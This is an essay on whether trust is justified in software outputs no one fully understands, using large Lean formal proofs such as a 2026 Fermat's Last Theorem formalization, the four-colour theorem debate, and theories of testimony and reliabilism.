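# Justified trust in software outputs that no single person fully understands

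## What it means that no one understands a program

Whether trust in software is justified is a question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and the grounds for belief. Scientists, engineers, doctors and police officers act on the outputs of programs that none of them could follow from start to finish. A person who doubts a conclusion can ordinarily go back over the reasoning that led to it. No one can do that with a program that is too large, too fast or too strange to follow, so any grounds for acting on its output must come from something other than retracing its steps.

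A formal proof from August 2026 is an extreme case. Over eleven days, dozens of copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. The new version runs to 13 million lines, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. It is longer mostly because Claude wrote it in Lean, a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof written in its language. A proof for human readers skips steps they will find obvious and relies on centuries of earlier publications. A Lean proof must include every step, and only a small fraction of the earlier mathematics exists in a form Lean can use.

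Nobody appears to have read the whole result, which would take more than twelve years at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, every day of the year. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a human effort to formalize the same theorem, writes on his blog in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he compiled the code and ran a standard checking tool on it. He read very little of it. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he had an AI agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, then inspected the roughly 100 lines it returned. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that during the run a human reviewer looked closely enough at one finished portion to notice that it used a different argument from the one specialists usually cite. So the physicist Nishant Sahdev slightly overstates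 the case when he predicts, in the newspaper opinion piece *The century of the checker & will it matter for India’s story?* (2026), that no human being will ever read the file or even spot-check it. But Anthropic's document also quotes the project's own admission that the proof "has not been refereed as mathematics".

The Fermat proof is large by the standards of late 2026, but it is not the largest. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, gives about 500,000 lines for the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack equal spheres, which took people about 20 work-years. He puts Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean, at 2.5 million lines. On 15 October 2026, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, listed several big projects, the largest of which had more than 50 million lines. It was a proof of a result in information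 theory known as the General Courtade–Kumar theorem. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, also mentions proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines. Line counts are a rough measure. Some 2.5 million of the Fermat lines are generated boilerplate, and about a fifth of the lines in its proof files are verbatim copies of material elsewhere in the project. Another machine-written proof, on sphere packing in 24 dimensions, shrank from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000 after pruning. But even if the Fermat proof were half as long, reading it would still take six years instead of twelve.

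### Three situations behind one phrase

A number theorist could give a fair account of how the Fermat proof goes without opening any of its files. People wrote the single line that states its goal, and the proof follows a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument, which specialists know well. Buzzard judges that the formalization follows the early literature faithfully and adds nothing. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, had AI agents compare selected parts of the code with the source papers. Some intermediate results were narrower than the published ones and some correspondences remained unresolved, but none of the differences established an error. The phrase "no one understands the program" covers at least three different situations, which call for different remedies.

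Every part of a program may have someone who understands it, even though no one understands the whole. Mathlib, for example, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. More than 700 people have contributed to it, and human experts check what goes in. For any given definition, someone knows, or at least once did, exactly what it means and why it takes that form, but no one knows this for all of them.

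A program's run may also be too long to follow, even though people fully understand the rules. Formal proof checking is an example. Hales points out that a person could in theory check a formal proof by hand, since this only requires applying the fundamental rules of logic repeatedly, but mathematicians leave it to computers because there are so many steps. A clean build of the Fermat project, in which Lean compiles and checks everything from source, takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores. A logician could explain any single inference in it, but there are far too many to follow them all.

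Lastly, there may be some part that nobody understands. Buzzard describes a likely instance in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The proof is in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of that library. Around 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem says, including those of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases that belong to no regular family. Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. Group theorists have studied the sporadic groups for decades, but as of November 2026 nobody had compared the code with the groups, which a patient expert could do.

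When different people understand different parts of a program, we need to know whether the parts fit together and whether the people behind them are dependable. When a run is too long for anyone to follow, we need to know whether the machine followed the rules. When nobody has understood a part, there is no one to ask about it, so someone has to read it or find outside evidence about it. The Fermat proof involves all three problems: it builds on Mathlib, its check is too long for anyone to follow, and it contains about 533,000 machine-written helper lemmas, most of which probably no one has ever looked at.

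### Opacity

Philosophers of computing call this lack of understanding opacity. Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition in 2004 and repeated it in 2009, and *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) starts from it. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person X at a time t if and only if there is some "epistemically relevant" element of the process that X does not know at t. An element is relevant if it bears on whether the result is right. Humphreys also calls a process *essentially* opaque to X, a stronger notion, if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of the relevant elements. A process can be essentially opaque even if no particular step is beyond X's grasp, because X might be able to check any single step of a long calculation and still be unable to check them all.

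In these terms, no one understands a program when it is opaque to each person. This can happen in two ways. Let K(x, e) mean "person x knows element e". The knowledge may be scattered, so that each element is known by someone, ∀e ∃x K(x, e), but no one knows them all. Or there may be some element that no one knows, ∃e ∀x ¬K(x, e). A run too long for anyone to follow is hard to classify this way, because people have examined hardly any of its steps, yet anyone who knows the rules could justify any step on request.

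In their restatement, Durán and Formanek read the relevant elements as the steps of a justification, that is, an argument that leads to the result. They divide knowing the steps into having access to them and being able to survey them. A person lacks access if the machine generates and discards steps faster than she can take them in, or if her memory cannot hold them. Surveying means checking the steps against a set of rules. A person can survey a justification only if it has a finite number of steps and she can finish checking them, and the number of steps and amount of time allowed depend on who is checking. A process is then opaque to a person X at a time t if and only if X does not have access to, and cannot survey, all of the steps. Taken literally, the "and" would require both failures, but their discussion suggests that one is enough, since they ask whether a person with full access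 could also check every step and answer that in most cases she probably could not.

The Fermat proof illustrates the difference. Anthropic has put the files on GitHub, so anyone can access the full text, but no one can survey it. The Tau Ceti definitions are harder to classify. A competent group theorist has access to those 5,600 lines and could survey them. Humphreys's definition depends on what X *does* know at t, so it makes them opaque to everyone who has not yet surveyed them. The restated definition depends on what X *can* survey, so they are arguably not opaque to the group theorist. Humphreys's definition is better when the question is whether anyone has actually surveyed the text.

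On either version, opacity is relative to a person and a time. Durán and Formanek show this with "hello world", a beginner's program that prints a greeting. Suppose a programmer who knows the processor's logic circuits and the rest of the hardware writes one directly in machine code. Its execution is not opaque to her, because she can justify every step from what she already knows. She can treat the result of a half-adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits, as a single step because she knows how the circuit works. The execution is opaque to a colleague who has never studied hardware, even if he runs the same program on the same machine. It was also opaque to her before she learned about circuits, and it may become so again if she forgets what she learned.

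Whether a process is essentially opaque depends on how one reads "impossible". Durán and Formanek settle on a common-sense reading, in which the limits are those of human action, with finite time, space and mental capacities. They reject logical impossibility as the standard because the idea of a being that surveys billions of steps contains no contradiction. On the common-sense reading, most of the processing in computational science is essentially opaque to human beings, though Julian Newman has denied that this need be so for well-structured software. A sceptic could then argue that if being justified in believing a result requires surveying the steps that led to it, hardly anyone is justified in believing the results of a large computation. Durán and Formanek reject that requirement and defend a form of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified by the reliability of the process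 that produced it.

### What it is for an output to be right

Opacity concerns how a program reaches its output, not whether the output is right. A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program must do, or of what a theorem says. *Verification* means showing that the program meets its specification, or that the proof establishes its stated theorem. In the Fermat project, the specification is the one-line statement of the goal, the only Lean that people wrote during the run, and verification is the machine's check of everything beneath it. A process can therefore be opaque even when its specification is clear to anyone who knows school algebra. Not all specifications are this simple, and the one for the sporadic groups takes thousands of lines.

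*Validation* is showing that a model is accurate enough about its target for a stated use. Suppose a program that predicts the tides in a harbour is specified to solve certain equations to within a centimetre. Verification would show that it does. A ship relying on its predictions could still run aground, because the equations leave out the effect of wind. Validation would test whether the equations describe the harbour well enough to bring in a ship with half a metre to spare, and the result might be different for a rowing boat. Pure mathematics has no external target to match, which is one reason why formal proofs make such clean examples and why one should be careful about generalizing from them.

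### Reliance, trust and justification

People often have to act before anyone has settled such questions. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) discuss KIARA, a research project developing a robot for hazards such as dirty bombs. The robot can measure radiation while an operator steers it remotely. It uses AI components for some functions, such as recognizing objects and opening doors. Hundreds of developers may have contributed to these components, and outsiders cannot see how good their work is or how they tested it. Schmidt and Blatt ask how a police officer investigating a suspected bomb laboratory can be reasonably sure that the robot is doing what it is supposed to do.

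*Reliance* is acting on the assumption that an output is right, whatever one's grounds. An officer who plans her entry around a robot's radiation reading relies on that reading, even if she is unsure of it and uses it only because going in without one would be worse. If she trusts the reading, she also believes it. *Justified trust* is reliance backed by good grounds for thinking the output is right, even though the user cannot follow how the system produced it.

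"Justified" has two main senses, which Schmidt and Blatt call internal and external. A belief is internally justified if the person who holds it can give good reasons for it. It is externally justified if it results from a process that is likely enough to produce true beliefs in the circumstances, whether or not anyone knows this. A belief can be justified in one sense but not the other. If the robot's readings are nearly always accurate, but the officer has never wondered about their accuracy and could not say why she believes them, her belief is only externally justified. If she has studied a careful test report that, unknown to her, describes a different model, and her robot is faulty, she has reasons that are good as far as she can tell, but her belief does not come from a reliable process.

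Buzzard has good internal justification because he can say what he compiled, which tool he ran and which lines he inspected. Whether he is also justified in the external sense depends on how often such checks accept a bad proof, which he can't establish just by listing them. This mattered little in his case because he was already 99.9% sure that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was sound. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, around 45% of them with some Lean code. By contrast, readers of a new theorem in those papers have no thirty-year-old proof, already examined by specialists, to rely on.

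## Whether relying on a large system is like consulting an oracle

Someone who accepts a new theorem only because a machine has checked it can seem no better placed than the Greeks who asked the priestess at Delphi whether to go to war. An *oracle* is a source whose answers people accept although they can check neither its workings nor the answers themselves. The argument for calling large computer systems oracles has three premises:

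1. The user of a large system cannot follow the process that produces its answers.
2. Whoever cannot follow a process has no reasons of their own for accepting its answers.
3. To accept answers without reasons of one's own is to consult an oracle.

So relying on a large system is like consulting an oracle. This conclusion follows only if "reasons of one's own" means the same thing both times it occurs. Critics of computing have made similar arguments since the early 1970s, though usually less formally and often with more concern for responsibility than for knowledge.

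### Systems without authors

In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum discusses systems such as those the American military used to select targets in Vietnam. He writes that teams of programmers built these systems over many years, and that most of the original programmers had left by the time anyone used them. From then on, no single person or small team could understand how the systems worked. Decisions came to depend on rules that no one knew explicitly, and no one could safely change those rules, because a substantial change to a system that nobody understands will probably break it. Weizenbaum quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had warned in 1960 that people might not understand a machine until long after their criticism of it could do any good.

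When Weizenbaum's father settled arguments by saying "it is written", Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine its author, and agree or disagree. The Pentagon's systems had, in effect, no authors, so an official who deferred to "what the machine says" had no theory or person to argue with.

Joseph Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, has a chapter on incomprehensible programs. Buchanan's *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) describes the book as being about the immorality of giving computers tasks that only humans ought to do. The University of St Andrews lecture slide *What computers shouldn't do* lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among those tasks, and gives the incomprehensibility of large AI programs as a special reason not to use them for such work. The slide adds that a person may know how Deep Blue,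 a later chess computer, works and still not know why it made a particular move against Garry Kasparov.

Ronni Rosenberg, a student of Weizenbaum's, argues in her MIT master's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), that the less people understand a system, the more they have to trust it. Part of her reasoning is that a user who doubts an output can either redo the computer's work or accept the output uncritically, and few users have the time or money to redo the work. She writes that when people do not understand the systems they use, their belief in the correctness of those systems "reduces to faith".

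People also trust colleagues whose reasoning they have not followed. Rosenberg, borrowing from Weizenbaum's book, thinks such trust is justified because all humans share some formative experiences that no machine has had. These shared experiences may explain how one person can guess what another means or wants. But they do not make a colleague's calculations more accurate, and users often need to know only whether an output is accurate.

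John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book, and the two argued over a draft of the review in the spring of 1976. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) goes through five "main points" that McCarthy had found in the book, and none of them is about incomprehensible programs. But McCarthy (1976) does touch on the subject in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, where he says that if someone puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, the assumptions are at fault and rationality is not. The assumptions may be bad data or, worse, built into the program. This is a fair reply wherever someone can find the wrong assumption, but Weizenbaum's complaint in 1972 was about systems in which nobody could.

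### The four-colour theorem

Philosophers took up the same question over the four-colour theorem in pure mathematics, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour. The problem dates from 1852, when a student noticed that four colours were enough for the counties of England. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976. According to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*, their proof filled more than 500 pages, and a computer checked almost 2,000 cases.

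Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They listed arrangements of neighbouring countries and showed, largely by hand, that at least one must occur in this map. They used a computer to show that none of them can. The countries surrounding an arrangement are called its ring. Removing the arrangement leaves a smaller map, so four colours are enough for it. In the simplest cases, the program showed that every colouring of the ring either extends to the countries inside or can be made to do so by swapping two colours in part of the map outside. The whole map then needs only four colours, which contradicts the supposition.

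The largest rings had 14 countries, and each such ring has 3¹⁴ + 3 = 4,782,972 colourings in which neighbours differ, or 199,291 if colourings that differ only by swapping colours count as one. The checks took about 1,200 hours of computer time. Many mathematicians objected to the proof because no one could repeat all the checks by hand.

Thomas Tymoczko argued in a 1979 article that people can survey a traditional proof but could not survey the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem. At the crucial point, the reader finds only the assurance that a computer has done the work. Tymoczko compared this with an imaginary case on Mars, where mathematics develops much like ours until a genius named Simon appears. Simon proves many results in the ordinary way, but then begins to write that a proof is too long to include and that he has verified it himself. Other Martians can sometimes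 reconstruct the missing proof, but Simon's prestige is so great that even when they can't, they accept the result on the grounds that "Simon says".

Most readers will feel that the Martians are wrong to accept a result because "Simon says". Tymoczko argued that "by computer" has the same form, since both are appeals to an authority. If one is legitimate and the other bizarre, he thought, the only possible explanation is that there is strong evidence for the reliability of computers and none for Simon's. This slightly understates the Martians' evidence, because they managed to reconstruct some of Simon's results. But those are presumably the easier ones, so they are weak evidence of his accuracy on the rest. Tymoczko accepted the four-color theorem, but concluded that mathematicians know it partly by something like experiment, and that calling the argument a proof changes what "proof" means.

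Three replies appeared in 1980. In one, Paul Teller argued that surveying a proof is a way to check that it is a proof, not part of what makes it one. On this view, Appel and Haken changed how mathematicians check proofs but not the concept of proof. In another, E. R. Swart regarded the computer as a faster pencil and paper, less prone to slips than a person working through a long list of cases. He proposed the word "agnogram" for a statement that people have checked as well as they can but not well enough to call it a theorem.

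Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed with Tymoczko that the proof depends on empirical assumptions, but denied that this was new. Anyone who relies on a computation assumes that the method is sound, that the program carries out the method, that the machine runs the program correctly, and that the reported result is the one the machine obtained. Someone calculating by hand makes similar assumptions about herself. For example, adding the numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing them into 50 sums of 101 still requires her to multiply 50 by 101 correctly.

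In 2004 Georges Gonthier, of Microsoft Research, finished a formal proof of the four-color theorem in the proof assistant Coq, using a later version of the argument with 633 arrangements. He proved inside Coq that his program for checking the arrangements was correct, and then had Coq run it. Mathematicians no longer had to make two of Detlefsen and Luker's assumptions separately, that the method was sound and that the program carried it out, because Coq had checked both. They still had to assume that Coq and the machine worked properly. Science News reports that Hales called the result "one of the most meticulously verified proofs in history".

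Gonthier's proof is no easier to survey than Appel and Haken's, since it spells out steps that they left to the reader. It therefore doesn't answer Tymoczko's objection that people can't survey the proof, but it does add evidence of reliability. By Tymoczko's own account, such evidence is all that distinguishes the computer from Simon.

Human referees would not necessarily have done better. Hales submitted his original proof of the Kepler conjecture with 300 pages of text and 40,000 lines of code. The editor called the referees' effort unprecedented in his experience. They ended up 99 percent certain that the proof was correct, but could not check the code at all. A reader who accepted the theorem because a journal had accepted it was relying on people who had not followed the whole proof either.

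### Reasons about a process

The first premise, that a user cannot follow the process, may be true or false depending on how closely she needs to follow it. Opacity also depends on the person. Rosenberg notes that an airline reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day and baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. Rosenberg's example of a very large system that people nevertheless understand is MACSYMA, which solves problems in integral calculus. Most of its users know nothing about its code, but they know enough mathematics to catch a mistake. If MACSYMA gives (x − 1)eˣ as an integral of xeˣ, a user can check the answer by differentiating it, which gives eˣ + (x − 1)eˣ = xeˣ.

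Weizenbaum had made the same exception for Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics (no relation to Lean's Mathlib). Programming errors aside, a user who rejects one of its results must be disagreeing with a specific mathematical theory. So both writers were worried about consulting patchworks of programming with no explicit theory behind them as oracles, not about every large system.

The second premise, that people who cannot follow a process have no reasons of their own for believing its answers, depends on what counts as a reason. A reason to believe an answer can be a step in working it out, such as carrying the one in an addition, or a fact about the source. Someone who uses a calculator may know that it has been right about sums she could do herself, that a second calculator agrees with it, and that a calculator that could not add would not stay on sale for long. These are her own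 reasons, and she can give them without knowing how the circuits work.

The argument fails because no single meaning of "reasons" makes both its second and third premises true. If only steps count as reasons, the second premise is true, but the third then implies that anyone who reads a thermometer is consulting an oracle. If facts about the source also count, the third premise becomes more plausible, but the second is false.

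A defender of the argument could object that most users get these facts second-hand. They have not tested the calculator themselves but have grown up among people who use calculators without trouble. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough to justify their trust, and theories of entitlement and reliabilism are attempts to specify when it is.

Weizenbaum's examples suggest a better defence. Suppose a program ranks villages as targets. No accepted theory determines the right ranking, no one will ever find out what would have happened under a different one, and the people who knew why a certain rule was included have left. An officer who uses the program can have no useful evidence about how often it is right, because nobody has any, so the second premise is close to true of her. But her problem comes from the lack of any standard for judging the answers, and it would remain even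 if the program were ten lines long and she had read them all.

### What Delphi lacked

Greeks who consulted Delphi had other problems besides not knowing how the priestess arrived at her answers. Herodotus tells how Croesus, king of Lydia, tried to test several oracles before trusting one. On an agreed day, his messengers asked each oracle what the king was doing at that moment. Delphi correctly answered that he was boiling a tortoise and a lamb in a bronze pot. Croesus then asked whether to attack Persia, and the oracle told him that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and ended up destroying his own empire. When he complained, the priestess replied that he should have asked which empire the oracle meant.

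In this story Croesus independently tests the oracle, but on a question quite unlike the one he cared about. When the important answer misleads him, he is told that he misread it. Delphi's answers were not repeatable either. In 480 BC the Athenians disliked its answer about the coming Persian invasion, asked again, and got a different one. A pocket calculator, a weather forecast and a proof assistant all do better than the oracle, though in different ways.

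| Source | Can users check the answers independently? | Does the same question get the same answer? | Can people trace an error to its cause? | Can people inspect the parts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Seldom, and usually too late | Not reliably | No | No |
| Pocket calculator | Yes, by hand or with another calculator | Yes | Usually | Yes, but only engineers |
| Weather forecast | Yes, by waiting | Largely, given the same data and program | Sometimes | Yes, but only specialists |
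| Proof assistant | Yes, with a different checker | Yes | Usually, often to a particular line | Yes, if the code is public |

People can sometimes notice and trace errors in larger machines, as they can with a calculator. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that a computer with Intel's Pentium processor was getting some divisions slightly wrong. Engineers traced the fault to five missing entries in a table on the chip. Weizenbaum himself mentions a programming error that destroyed 117 high-altitude weather balloons at once in September 1971. He tells the story as a warning, which it is, but people also saw the damage and found the cause.

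Anyone can see whether it rained, but a single dry day does not show whether a forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain was right. One has to collect many such forecasts and see whether it rained on about seven in ten of those days. The proof assistant Lean, by contrast, rejects a faulty step at once and marks the line. But if it ever accepted a false theorem, no event as easy to observe as the weather would reveal the mistake. Someone would have to run another checker or find a contradiction.

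The table shows how easily people could discover that a source was wrong, not how often it is wrong. Forecasters are often wrong, but people can discover their errors. Simon may never have made a mistake, but the Martians could confirm this only for results they reached without him. The program that ranks villages would probably do well on repeatability and badly on everything else. Repeatability alone is weak evidence that a program is right, since a faulty program can repeat its mistakes exactly.

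### Taking Lean's word for it

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, accepts that theorems checked in Lean are true, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls his belief in them "basically an appeal to authority". He was responding to OpenAI's 722 papers, and was troubled that people treated the problems as solved on the day of release. By his standard, he does not know that the results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

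Friedman takes this standard from Descartes, who resolved to accept nothing of which he was not entirely convinced. Friedman admits that it is too strict for most of life, but argues that mathematicians can hold to it because the objects they study are abstract. They also learn from doubting. In an example Friedman borrows from the mathematician David Bessis, a person tries to picture a straight line that crosses a circle at three points. She fails, and through the attempt she comes to see why there can be at most two. She would not gain that understanding from a message that Lean had accepted the theorem.

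Other critics go further. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, hold that a proof must be intelligible to people and give them insight. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that solving problems mechanically, without the human process of understanding them, produces "dead logical artifacts". These are views about what proofs are for, and they could be correct even if all the theorems were true and an engineer could safely rely on them.

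DeMillo and Lipton make one argument that bears directly on trust. Mathematicians have come to believe theorems by reading, criticizing and reusing them, but human attention is limited, and a flood of papers that nobody reads will not get this scrutiny. OpenAI has withdrawn three of its papers over a sign error, and Xena notes that none of the three came with Lean code. This is only weak evidence in Lean's favour, because about 55 percent of the papers had no Lean code, so a single error shared by three papers could easily have fallen among them by chance.

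The best answer to Friedman came from a dispute over the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, a week after Friedman's essay appeared, Levent Alpöge announced a proof, produced with Claude's help and checked in Lean. Angela Collier, an astrophysicist who makes popular science videos, posted a parody in which the proud owner of an AI proof says that it is 250,000 pages long, "so you cannot check it". The blogger sunshowers (2026), in *When science communicators spread misinformation*, replied that anyone can check it, and that many people have. A doubter does not have to take Alpöge's or Claude's word for any step of the proof, because she can download the files, compile them, and run more than one independently written checker. She must still accept that Lean's logical system is sound and that the checkers apply it correctly,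 and she must confirm that the theorem in the file is the Riemann hypothesis.

The Martians could do nothing like this with Simon. They relied on his authority because nobody else could check his results, whereas other people can repeat Lean's check of a proof. Friedman's standard also implies that most mathematicians do not know many of the results on which their own work depends, since few have studied every theorem they cite. He may accept this, but then he is describing an especially demanding kind of knowledge, and people can have good grounds for relying on a theorem without it.

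His description does fit someone who reads "verified in Lean" in a news story and checks no further. This reader is trusting other people's word that somebody ran the check, that it succeeded, and that the formal statement matches the headline. If she has reason to think these people are competent and honest, and knows that others would gladly expose their errors or lies, her appeal to authority is reasonable, much like a patient's trust in a laboratory test.

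Friedman also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who sees deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who will not believe a claim unless compelled. He calls formal verification a mechanized version of the sceptic's attitude. The machine checks very thoroughly whether each step follows, but it cannot check whether a definition captures what mathematicians had in mind. El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much this leaves for people to do in ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026. Lean had checked 20.6 megabytes of proofs, and people needed to examine 55.6 kilobytes of statements, about as much text as a long magazine article. A sceptic could read the statements in a day, but judging them would take longer because she would need to know the mathematics behind each of the 218 definitions written specially for these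 results.

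## Whether a belief can be justified without following the reasons

A newspaper reader may believe a new theorem because mathematicians say that Lean accepted it. She has reasons to trust the mathematicians, but she has never seen the proof. Most people hold most of their beliefs about medicine, physics and history this way. Philosophers disagree about what justifies such beliefs. Some point to other people's reasons, some to a default right to accept what one is told, and some to the reliability of the process that produced the belief.

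### Reasons that other people hold

Hardwig (1985) begins *Epistemic Dependence* by listing things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

Hardwig considers a case in which person A has evidence for a proposition p. Person B has none of it, but has good reasons to think that A has carried out the inquiry needed to get it. Hardwig argues that B then has good reasons to believe p, even if B could not understand A's evidence. He struggled with first-year calculus and thinks he may never be able to follow the case for relativity. He adds that if beliefs that rest on other people's evidence were irrational, the members of a culture would become less rational as its knowledge grew.

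Hardwig also argues that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient who doubts her cardiologist can ask other doctors, but then she relies on more experts. If she reads up on her condition and makes her own diagnosis, she will probably do worse. She may still refuse to defer if she has reason to think the expert is lying, biased or covering for colleagues. And if the best experts disagree, he thinks she should suspend judgement if she can.

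One objection concerns Hardwig's claim that B's reasons are not evidence for p. Suppose B thinks p is as likely as not, and knows that A gets 95 percent of such questions right, whichever answer is correct. When B learns that A believes p, B should become 95 percent confident of it. It seems natural to call anything with that effect evidence. Hardwig replies that, whatever one calls B's reasons, they depend on A's. Probability theory can express this. If E is A's evidence, then for someone able to assess E fully,

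P(p | E and A believes p) = P(p | E).

Once we have taken a person's evidence into account, their opinion adds no further support. So if a thousand people believe a theorem because one mathematician checked it, the theorem is supported by only one check.

Software is a harder case for Hardwig's view that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. His main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. After some 50 person-years of work on the equipment, about 50 physicists collected the data. Five groups then examined more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events, and used computers to pick out the 47 they were looking for. One author told Hardwig that many of the others would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper.

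According to Hardwig, either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence, or only the community knows it. In *Believing on Trust*, Kappel (2014) develops the first option by proposing a way for trust to give individuals knowledge. Both options work well for Mathlib, where somebody understands each part, but neither obviously works for a computation whose steps no person or group has gone through.

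But the physicists' work already included a computation of this kind, and they presumably accepted its results because they had reason to think the programs measured events correctly. So a chain can end with someone who has evidence about a process, even if nobody has followed its steps. Buzzard, who compiled the Fermat proof and ran a checker on it, is at the end of such a chain. Hardwig explains how a newspaper reader can rely on Buzzard's reasons, but he doesn't explain what makes those reasons good.

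### A default right to accept what one is told

Hardwig thinks B needs good reasons to trust A, but the philosopher Tyler Burge thinks B often needs none. Burge holds that a person is entitled to accept what an apparently rational source presents as true, as long as she understands it and has no stronger reason to doubt it. He uses "entitlement" to mean a warrant that a person can have without being able to state it.

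Burge argues that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, because intelligible statements rarely come about by accident. A rational source is in turn a sign that the statement is true, because reason is a guide to truth. Both signs can mislead, since people lie and make mistakes, but Burge thinks it is up to the doubter to give a reason for doubt. He compares accepting someone's word with relying on memory. Someone working through a long proof relies on her memory of the earlier lines, and she could not prove that her memory was reliable without relying on it again.

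Burge's 1998 article *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* extended this view to computers. People design a theorem-proving program to give true answers, and its output is intelligible, so a reader can be entitled to accept it. Tymoczko had argued that mathematicians know the four-colour theorem partly by something like experiment, because their evidence that computers are reliable comes from experience. On Burge's view, the reader doesn't need that evidence as a premise. She has to see the printout to read it, but the same is true of a handwritten proof, which nobody considers an experiment.

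It is hard to find a case where this entitlement supports a belief on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* uses the term "null setting" for a conversation in which the hearer has no special knowledge of the speaker, as when someone asks a stranger for directions. Even then, according to the entry, the hearer will probably notice whether the stranger is a local. People seldom see a program's output without knowing something about its source, so a belief that seems to rest on this entitlement may actually rest on background evidence.

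John Symons and Ramón Alvarado argued in 2019 that scientists should not trust computer simulations by default. They hold that science has stricter norms than everyday conversation, so scientists should base their trust in a simulation on empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory. For example, a program that simulates air flowing over a wing divides the air into a grid of cells and solves approximate equations for each cell. If the cells are too large, the program can produce a plausible but wrong figure for the lift. An engineer can understand that figure perfectly without learning anything about the size of the cells.

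A defender of Burge could reply that the engineer's knowledge of grids gives her a reason for doubt, which removes her entitlement until she has checked. The defender could also distinguish simulations from proofs, because a valid proof with true premises has a true conclusion, while a simulation usually starts from assumptions that its makers know to be false in detail.

These replies preserve Burge's principle, but it then justifies little trust in software. Anyone who knows that programs have bugs already has some reason to doubt a program's output, so she needs evidence that the output is correct. Burge's first step is also weaker for software than for people, because a one-line program can print "This bridge is safe" about every bridge, and the sentence will be intelligible each time.

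### Reliable processes and the evidence for them

Durán and Formanek call their form of reliabilism *computational reliabilism*. On this view, a belief based on a simulation's results is justified if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it tends to give correct results.

Alvin Goldman, who developed reliabilism in the 1970s, gives the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from a bad machine is just luck. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) adds that reliability is a tendency and not merely a track record. A program that has been right five times out of five may still be a bad one, because a reliable program would usually be right over a suitable range of cases, including ones that have not yet come up.

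The main rival view is evidentialism. In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) hold that the quality of the evidence determines whether a belief is justified. On this view, a program's reliability does not help justify a person's belief in its output unless she has evidence that the program is reliable. Durán and Formanek partly address this concern. They hold that reliability justifies the belief, but that a researcher who says a simulation is reliable must give reasons, and the methods behind those reasons must be reliable too. Their example is a simulation of neighbourhood segregation that starts by placing households at random. If the random-number generator is faulty, researchers cannot trust the results. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reliable methods ends.

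They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. They consider verification and validation the strongest because these draw on mathematics and measurement. Verifying a simulation includes looking for mistakes in the input and estimating the error that comes from solving continuous equations in finite steps.

The second source is robustness analysis, which means checking whether models with different structures give the same answer. Marco Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other divided the population into areas linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the area-based model predicted that 5 to 10 percent more of the population would fall ill, because it assumed that people within an area mix evenly. The agreement on timing is good evidence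 only against mistakes that the models did not share. Both models started from the same initial conditions, for example, so an error there could have shifted both peaks together.

The third source is the history of successes and failures with a technique. Durán mentions Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and the machine had no backup safety mechanism. Competent programmers now try to avoid these faults. But a method with a long record in one field may fail in another, and even within one field, it is unclear how many successes are enough.

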